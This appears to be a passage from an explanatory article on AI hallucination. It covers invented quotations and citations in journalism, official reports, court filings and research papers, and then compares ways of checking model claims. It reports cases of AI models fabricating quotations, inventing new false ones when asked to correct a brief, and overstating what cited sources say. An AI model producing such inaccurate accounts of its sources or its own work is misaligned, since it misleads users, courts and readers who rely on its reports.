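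One of the people Vandermeersch misquoted rejects the idea that these were paraphrases. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) reports that he quoted eight commentators from an issue of the magazine about the future of journalism, but that the quotations weren't in it. The misquoted person, who wrote the article, searched for anything they had said about "immersive knowledge", the subject of the quotation attributed to them, and found nothing that could have been paraphrased.

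The technology site Ars Technica withdrew an article in February 2026 because it contained quotations falsely attributed to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software developer who had written a blog post about his dispute with an AI agent. The reporter said he had pasted the post into ChatGPT and ended up with paraphrases that he mistook for Shambaugh's own words. Steven Rosenbaum's book about truth and AI also attributed statements to people who hadn't made them.

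In a 2025 BBC test of four AI assistants, 13% of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles either differed from the original or weren't in the article. If the errors were independent, a writer who copied ten such quotations without checking would have about a 75% chance of publishing at least one false one.

A writer can check a quotation by asking the speaker, but speakers can misremember their own words, as John Dean did. Some of the people Vandermeersch quoted could say only that, as far as they remembered, they hadn't made the statements elsewhere. The absence of the words from the source he cited is stronger evidence than their memories.

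### Official reports

Governments and their consultants have published false references too. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund the Australian government part of its fee for a report that contained invented academic references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. In a corrected version, the firm disclosed that it had used a language model.

In South Africa's draft AI policy, at least 6 of the 67 sources (about 9%) were false. In a report from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, 26 of the 492 footnotes (about 5%) were wrong. We can calculate these rates because we know the total number of references, which Charlotin's database lacks. But both documents became news because of their errors, so the rates don't show how common false references are in official reports generally.

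A footnote can also be wrong without being a hallucination, because the author miscopied a web address or the website moved the page. A reference to a study that never existed is much stronger evidence of hallucination, though people also invented studies before language models existed.

A claim can be true even if the reference for it is invented. A policy, for example, may rest on sound reasoning but cite a paper that doesn't exist. But readers of an official report can't check the reasoning against that paper, and officials elsewhere may copy the reference into their own documents.

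### Fabricated references in research papers

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They classed a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of four large databases. They found 4,046 such references in 2,810 papers, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

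On average, only about one reference in 24,000 was fabricated, but the rate rose steeply. There were about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023, 51.3 by the end of 2025 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. With an average of 39 references per paper, the last figure is roughly one reference in 7,000.

The timing suggests that language models caused much of the increase. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. The researchers don't rule out other causes, including changes in how the archive indexes papers and more activity by paper mills (businesses that produce fraudulent research). A few fabricated references were already appearing in 2023, before the rise began, and nobody knows how many of these came from models.

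The fabricated references were hard to spot by eye because they fitted the paper's topic, followed the correct format, named real researchers and gave plausible years. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated, and all 18 matched its narrow surgical subject.

Searching for titles catches only some errors. It would catch the citation in the Anthropic case, where the article existed but the title was false. But it would miss a real title listed with the wrong authors, or a real paper that doesn't support the sentence citing it. Someone has to read the paper to catch that last error.

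Topaz began the study after an AI app that he was using to polish one of his own papers inserted a fake citation. He told CBS News (*AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*) that the citation got past several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it. The CBS article mistakenly says that more than 4,000 papers contained citations to non-existent research. That was the number of citations, and the article later correctly gives the number of papers as nearly 3,000.

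Another audit produced a much larger figure. *In Science Research, a Plague of Phony Citations Generated by AI* (Science and Culture, 2026) reports an estimate of 146,900 hallucinated citations in 2025 across four large collections of papers. Three of these consist mostly of preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review. That could explain part of the difference, but it probably matters more that the other team counted the fabricated references it found while this one estimated a total, so the two figures don't measure the same thing.

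Fabricated references kept increasing even as the newest models almost stopped producing them. Topaz points out, in comments reported by UA.News, that researchers also use older models. Publication takes months, so many papers from early 2026 would have contained text from models that were already out of date. When The Lancet published the audit, publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the affected papers, so readers will keep finding the false references even if authors stop adding new ones.

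### Tests of assistants on news and voting

Audits of chatbots can measure how often errors occur, which court records can't, because the testers know how many answers they checked and don't have to wait for someone to complain. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

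That figure counts several kinds of problem, so it isn't a hallucination rate. The most common was poor sourcing, such as a missing or misleading reference, which affected 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, including outdated information, affected 20%. For example, several assistants still named Francis as pope after he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Narrower definitions of hallucination exclude outdated answers like this. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

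A more recent audit, by the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, tested seven chatbots on questions about how to vote in the US midterm elections of November 2026. NPR (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, reported that 14% of their answers in October were wrong or outdated. Of the three chatbots whose results NPR gave, Claude did worst, with about one in three answers wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%.

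Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface instead of the ordinary website. The objection is reasonable, since most voters would use the website, where a chatbot may have extra instructions or direct people to official sources. But the non-profit says it got similar results there. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

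Claude's poor result is surprising, because a Claude model was the least likely of three to claim knowledge of invented people in *When the Text Is Silent*. The tests may have used different versions of Claude, and their tasks have little in common. A cautious model has a reason to abstain when asked about an invented name, but a polling deadline is real and may have changed since the model was trained. A low error rate on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence of a low error rate on another.

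Testers who ask mostly about recently changed rules will also find more errors than those who ask about long-standing ones. A voter can't use either group's average error rate to judge how likely the answer about their own polling place is to be wrong.

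## Which checks catch a false claim: trials of verification by models and by people

A model's wording is only a weak sign of whether a claim is false, so anyone who needs to rely on the claim has to test it another way. They can ask the model whether it is sure, which takes seconds, or read the document the claim describes, which may take an hour. Slower checks are generally better. A check's usefulness depends mainly on how many false claims it catches and how many true ones it passes.

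In a hypothetical example, a model writes 1,000 claims, 100 of which are false. A checker that catches 80% of the false claims and passes 95% of the true ones would let through 20 false claims and 855 true ones. False claims would fall from 10% of the original set to 2.3% of those that pass, but the checker would also reject 45 true claims.

### Asking the model whether it was right

The simplest check is to ask the same model whether its answer is correct. This could help because a model may be better at judging a finished answer than at producing it, just as people can often tell that a name is wrong even when they couldn't have recalled the right one.

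In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) had three models rewrite true sentences so that one key phrase was false, for example by making a Scottish musician Irish. Each model then judged a mix of true and altered sentences. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 22% of the false ones when it answered immediately and 58% when it reasoned step by step. Even with reasoning, it caught less than 40% of false statements about people and entertainment, but more than 80% of those about geography and companies.

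The models invented these falsehoods on request, so some were probably easier to spot than their genuine mistakes. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested genuine mistakes in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. They asked Google's Gemma 3 27B more than 7,000 trivia questions, then showed it each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct. Gemma labelled 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. It had answered 24.5% of the questions wrong, so if a user discarded every answer it rejected, about 18% of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

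The table shows what the rates from both experiments would do to a text in which 10% of the claims are false.

| Self-check | False claims caught | True claims passed | False share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, answering at once | 22% | 96% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B, on its own answers | 32% | 98% | 7.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, reasoning first | 58% | 89% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reasoning first | 69% | 92% | 3.7% |

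Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers supplied by the researchers than its own, especially when the supplied answers were implausible. This is partly expected, since a model's own mistakes are the answers it assigned the highest probability. But *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models missed, on average, 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they had the knowledge to catch. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 41.4%. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error led some models to correct it, so part of the problem seems to be that nothing in the text prompts them to reconsider.

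How well a model can check its own answers also depends on the kind of error. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested small models on difficult science questions and on questions built around common misconceptions. On the science questions, asking Qwen-7B whether its answer was right gave a confidence score with an AUROC of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. On the misconceptions, the AUROC was only 0.67. Another model, TinyLlama, scored 0.36 on the misconceptions, which means it tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. A model that has learned a misconception will usually rate it as correct, because it can only check the answer against what it has learned.

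Asking a model to correct its errors is riskier than asking it to find them, because it then has to write something new. In May 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana fined a lawyer named Wilkins $1,000 over a brief he had used Claude to write, and sent him on a three-hour course about using AI in legal work. According to the judge's order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026), a law clerk reviewed the first draft and found that Claude had invented quotations. Wilkins had Claude correct the errors and filed the new version without reading it. "Instead, Claude just made up more stuff," the judge wrote. The Straits Times reported that he found seven quotations that either weren't in the decisions cited or misrepresented them.

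The clerk's check worked, but Wilkins mistakenly treated the corrected draft as if the clerk had checked that too. If Claude had no copy of the decisions to read, it could only replace a false quotation by recalling a real one, which it had already failed to do. Wilkins promised that in future a person with a law degree would check every citation and quotation just before filing, which puts the check after any changes a model might make.

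### Asking several times and comparing the answers

When a model hasn't reliably learned a fact, it will often give a different answer each time it is asked. A user can therefore ask the same question in several separate sessions and distrust the answer if it changes. Researchers call this a self-consistency check.

To automate it, a program needs some way to tell whether two answers agree, since "Ottawa" and "It's Ottawa" use different words. Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues tested in 2024, compares meanings instead. The software has the model answer the question about ten times, with the temperature high enough for the answers to vary. It then sorts the answers into groups, putting two answers together only if each implies the other. A language model or a smaller specialised program makes that judgement. Finally, the software calculates

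SE = −Σ p·log₂ p

where p is the share of the answers that fall in each group, and the sum runs over all the groups.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Canada and replies "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". Half the answers mean Toronto, a quarter Montreal and a quarter Vancouver, so the entropy across these three groups is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. If all the answers meant Ottawa, there would be one group and the entropy would be zero.

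Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79. A version of the self-check, in which the model gives the probability that its own answer is true, scored 0.70. So comparing answers works better than asking the model to judge one, at least for the models of 2023 and 2024. Some of the remaining mistakes come from how the software groups answers. One model, asked when a British satellite service launched, answered "1998" on some runs and "1 October 1998" on others. The software put these in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

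Long answers need an extra step because a model that writes a biography twice may describe the person's family in one version and their career in the other, even if both are true. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into single claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times, and the software compared those answers with the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but it requires several extra answers for every sentence.

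A stricter rule is to abstain whenever the answers disagree. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) found that this reduces false answers but also leads models, particularly small ones, to withhold correct answers.

The main weakness of all these methods is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Li and colleagues found that about 12% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers on one test were identical in all ten runs. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected such errors by sampling 15 extra answers to each question and keeping the cases where all 15 repeated the mistake. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between runs, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the consistent ones, which is about the same as chance and sometimes worse.

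That result follows almost directly from the method, because an error that never varies has zero entropy. It matters because larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many consistent ones. The errors that remain as models improve may therefore be the ones that asking again is least likely to catch.

Li and colleagues tried to make consistent errors detectable by training models to vary their wording, hoping that wrong answers would then vary in meaning too. For Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions, this raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.73 to 0.84. Ordinary fine-tuning alone raised it to 0.80, so the added variety accounts for only part of the improvement.

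False claims that follow from earlier ones are also harder to catch. Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was about 30% lower on a false claim that came straight after another than on the first false claim in a run, and there were nearly four times as many of the later ones. Someone using semantic entropy to check a long answer should pay particular attention to the first claim it flags and be suspicious of any claims that depend on that one.

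If a model's training text contained a page wrongly listing Geoffrey Hinton among the pause letter's signatories, and little that contradicted it, the model might answer "yes" all ten times it was asked whether he signed, so repeating the question wouldn't expose the error.

### A second model as checker

Models from different companies may not share the same mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. They used this finding to build a detector that feeds one model's answer into a second model and checks the internal activity of both for signs of error. This raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's consistent errors on science questions from 0.73 to 0.83, even though they had trained the detector on a different set of questions.

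Other experiments are less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The most accurate models had the most similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Models that graded less accurate models gave them marks that were too high, because they accepted mistakes they would also have made.

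These results are compatible. The 9.6% is a share of all the questions on which Qwen was consistently wrong, including many that Llama would have got right, while the 60% is a share of only the questions that both models got wrong. Multiple-choice questions also make it easier to agree by chance. A second model will often catch an error, but its agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from an independent source.

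Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated how much less. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of r, they provide about as much independent evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

judges whose errors are unrelated. Ten small judges in their study had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. Three much stronger ones, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4. They all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. Taking a majority vote among them gave 93% accuracy, when each was about 92% accurate alone.

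The judges in this study were choosing the better of two responses, not checking facts, so the exact figures may differ for fact-checking. The same concern still applies, because models train on much of the same text and can all learn a false statement that appears in it.

Suppose the checker in the invented example learned from the same mistaken source as the model that wrote the claims, and so catches only 30% of the false ones instead of 80%. Then 70 false claims pass along with the 855 true ones, and 7.6% of what passes is false. Adding more checkers helps only if they miss different false claims. Adding an equally good and fully independent second checker to the original one would cut the false share from 2.3% to about 0.5%. If the second checker missed exactly the same claims as the first, all 20 false claims that passed the first would also pass the second.

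So the documents a checker is given probably matter more than which company made it. Two models answering from training can share an error that a single model with the right document would avoid.

### Search and citations

In retrieval, software turns the user's question into search queries, sends them to a search engine, and puts the best-matching pages or excerpts into the model's context. The model then writes an answer and attaches links. Research agents, such as OpenAI's and Google's Deep Research, repeat the search many times before writing a report with dozens of citations.

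How much retrieval lowers the error rate depends on the questions. It cut GPT-5's error rate on biographies by nearly three-quarters, but Claude Opus 4.5's by only half on the much harder questions in *HalluHard*. Retrieval can fail because the search misses the relevant page, the page contains an error, or the model misreports it.

The last of these is common. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports, then extracted each cited sentence and opened the page it linked to. A language model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows results for five of the commercial models.

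| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a link and sees a relevant page has therefore learned very little about whether the claim is right, because this checks only the first two columns, where the models hardly ever fail.

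The last column may be too harsh. The judge marked a claim as unsupported if the page contained nothing about it or if the judge was uncertain, so many of these claims could still be true. The software also applied a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the link may have been meant only for the last one.

Other tests give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 benchmark of 100 doctoral-level research tasks, on which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of the time for Claude with search. Even at 94%, about one citation in 17 doesn't support its claim. On a 2026 benchmark drawn from real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tests differ in their questions, their graders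 and what they count as support, so the lower numbers aren't evidence of a decline.

More searching can make a model's citations less reliable. Onweller and colleagues varied the number of searches and other steps that two models could take. When the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited pages fell from about 80% for both models to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 17% for GPT-5.4, though nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suggest that a model with more material to combine is more likely to attach a fact to the wrong source. This looks rather like source confusion in people, although the experiment doesn't show that the causes are similar.

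A citation can also support part of a claim while the model overstates the rest. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this smoothing. For each main conclusion in a report, one program searched the cited documents for evidence that supported it and another for evidence that limited or contradicted it. An automated judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (a fair account of the evidence) to 5 (the most overstated). For each of the seven systems, at least 22% of conclusions scored 3 or more. For Gemini Deep Research, the share was 85% to 93%, depending on the test.

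One of the seven, GPT-5.6 Luna, opened only 19% of the pages it cited, yet it was among the two systems that smoothed least. Unread sources evidently don't fully explain smoothing, although reading more of each page would probably reduce it, as Singha Roy and colleagues argue. Within any one system, the number of documents cited made almost no difference to smoothing.

A claim can match its cited source and still be false. Willison, in *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”*, describes a 2024 Google AI Overview with the false claim that a sequel to the film *Encanto* was coming out that August. The overview linked to a page that gave the same date, but the page was on a wiki where fans post ideas for films that don't exist. The model had repeated its source correctly, so a checker that compared the answer with the cited page would have passed it.

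Willison also points out that checking a report's references can't reveal what the report leaves out. If the searches never found Hinton's explanation of why he didn't sign, a report might cite several real pages about his fears of AI and lead readers to think he signed. Willison borrows a partial remedy from the digital-literacy researcher Mike Caulfield, which is to ask the model for the evidence for and against a claim. The search is then more likely to find pages that contradict the claim.

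### A person reading the primary source

The most reliable check is for a person to find the relevant passage in the document that the claim is about. Researchers grade automated methods against this check, so few trials have measured how well it works itself. People sometimes make mistakes when doing it, as Min and colleagues' annotators did. Reading the source also can't expose an error that began there, such as Sam Altman's forged signature.

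Still, it catches errors that the other checks miss. In May 2026 The New York Times corrected an article that had attributed a remark to Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives. According to the editors' note, which Willison reproduces, an AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. Asking the model again might have produced the same words, and a link to an article about Poilievre would have looked convincing. Anyone who searched his speech for the quotation would have found it missing.

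More often, people don't check the sources at all. Singha Roy and colleagues cite research suggesting that users increasingly treat AI-written reports as substitutes for reading the sources. The reports look thorough, which encourages this. Willison writes that headings, citations and confident arguments can make a research tool's output seem like the work of someone with a PhD. Tests of the citations themselves can't show how often readers open the links, or how much of their trust comes from the links simply being there. The court cases show that some professionals file citations they have never opened, even though they know a judge may open them.

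A model can speed up reading by finding the relevant passage, as long as a person then reads it in the original document. In 2025 Willison gave GPT-4.1 mini a file with two blank pages, one white and one black. It described a red maple leaf and the silhouette of a cat. The larger GPT-4.1 described both pages correctly. Quotations that a model attributes to a file are also generated text, but a person can check one in seconds by searching the file for a few of its words.

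### Whether checking takes longer than it saves

Checking every claim in an answer may well take more time than the model saved. At two minutes per claim, an answer with 40 claims takes 80 minutes to check.

The usual reply is that people should put more effort into checking when an error would do more harm. If a claim has a 3% chance of being false, a two-minute check is worth making when an error would waste more than about 67 minutes (2/0.03). By that standard, most of what people ask chatbots in a day, such as which herb goes with lamb, isn't worth checking, but a quotation in a court filing easily is, because a mistake can lead to a fine and a new brief. Damien Charlotin, who runs the database of court cases, similarly told the news agency AFP, in the article that The Straits Times published, that lawyers have to fit their checking to the issues at hand. He is testing an AI tool that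 looks for invented citations, but doesn't promise that it will be free of mistakes.

This reply works less well when someone else bears the consequences of an error. A New York judge quoted in the same article complained that invented citations waste the time and money of the court and the opposing side. Similarly, if the writer of a published text skips a two-minute check and 100 careful readers each make it, the writer saves two minutes and the readers spend more than three hours. Writers who consider only their own time are therefore likely to check less than they should.

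Checking a sample of citations is a reasonable compromise for a long report, but it works better for rejecting a bad report than for approving a good one. If 40% of the citations don't support their claims, a reader who checks five at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% fail, the chance is 23%, so a report could easily contain several bad citations even if the reader finds none. It makes more sense to check every claim the conclusion depends on, then use any remaining time to check names, numbers and quotations, where a small change makes the statement false and readers can't detect it from the surrounding text.

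Some of these checks also take much less than two minutes. Finding out whether a name is on a list is far quicker than deciding whether a report has summarised a scientific debate fairly.

### Did Hinton sign the pause letter?

Asking the same chatbot again, or asking another chatbot, produces more answers but doesn't settle the question. The following steps should settle it in a few minutes.

1. Break the sentence into atomic claims. "Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google over AI, signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause" contains a claim about his job, a claim about the letter's date and contents, and a claim about his signature. The first two are easy to confirm and have no bearing on the third. The note from the automated check that passed this error mentioned no names.

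2. Open the organiser's own list. This means the full list of signatories on the Future of Life Institute's page for "Pause Giant AI Experiments", not the text of the letter, a news report, or the list for a different statement. Hinton's name really is on two later lists, so opening the wrong one would seem to confirm the claim.

3. Search the list for a name that should be there, such as Yoshua Bengio. If the search doesn't find him, the page hasn't loaded the whole list, and failing to find Hinton would mean nothing. Then search for "Hinton" alone, because the entry could give his first name as Geoff.

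4. Look for the person's own statement, whatever the list shows. For Hinton, this is his explanation to CNN of why he didn't sign, which settles the question. Where no such statement exists, as with most of the lesser-known names, the honest answer may be that the person doesn't appear on the list.

5. Write down the date, the address of the page and the words used in the search. The list has changed before, so someone who repeats the search next year may be looking at a different one.
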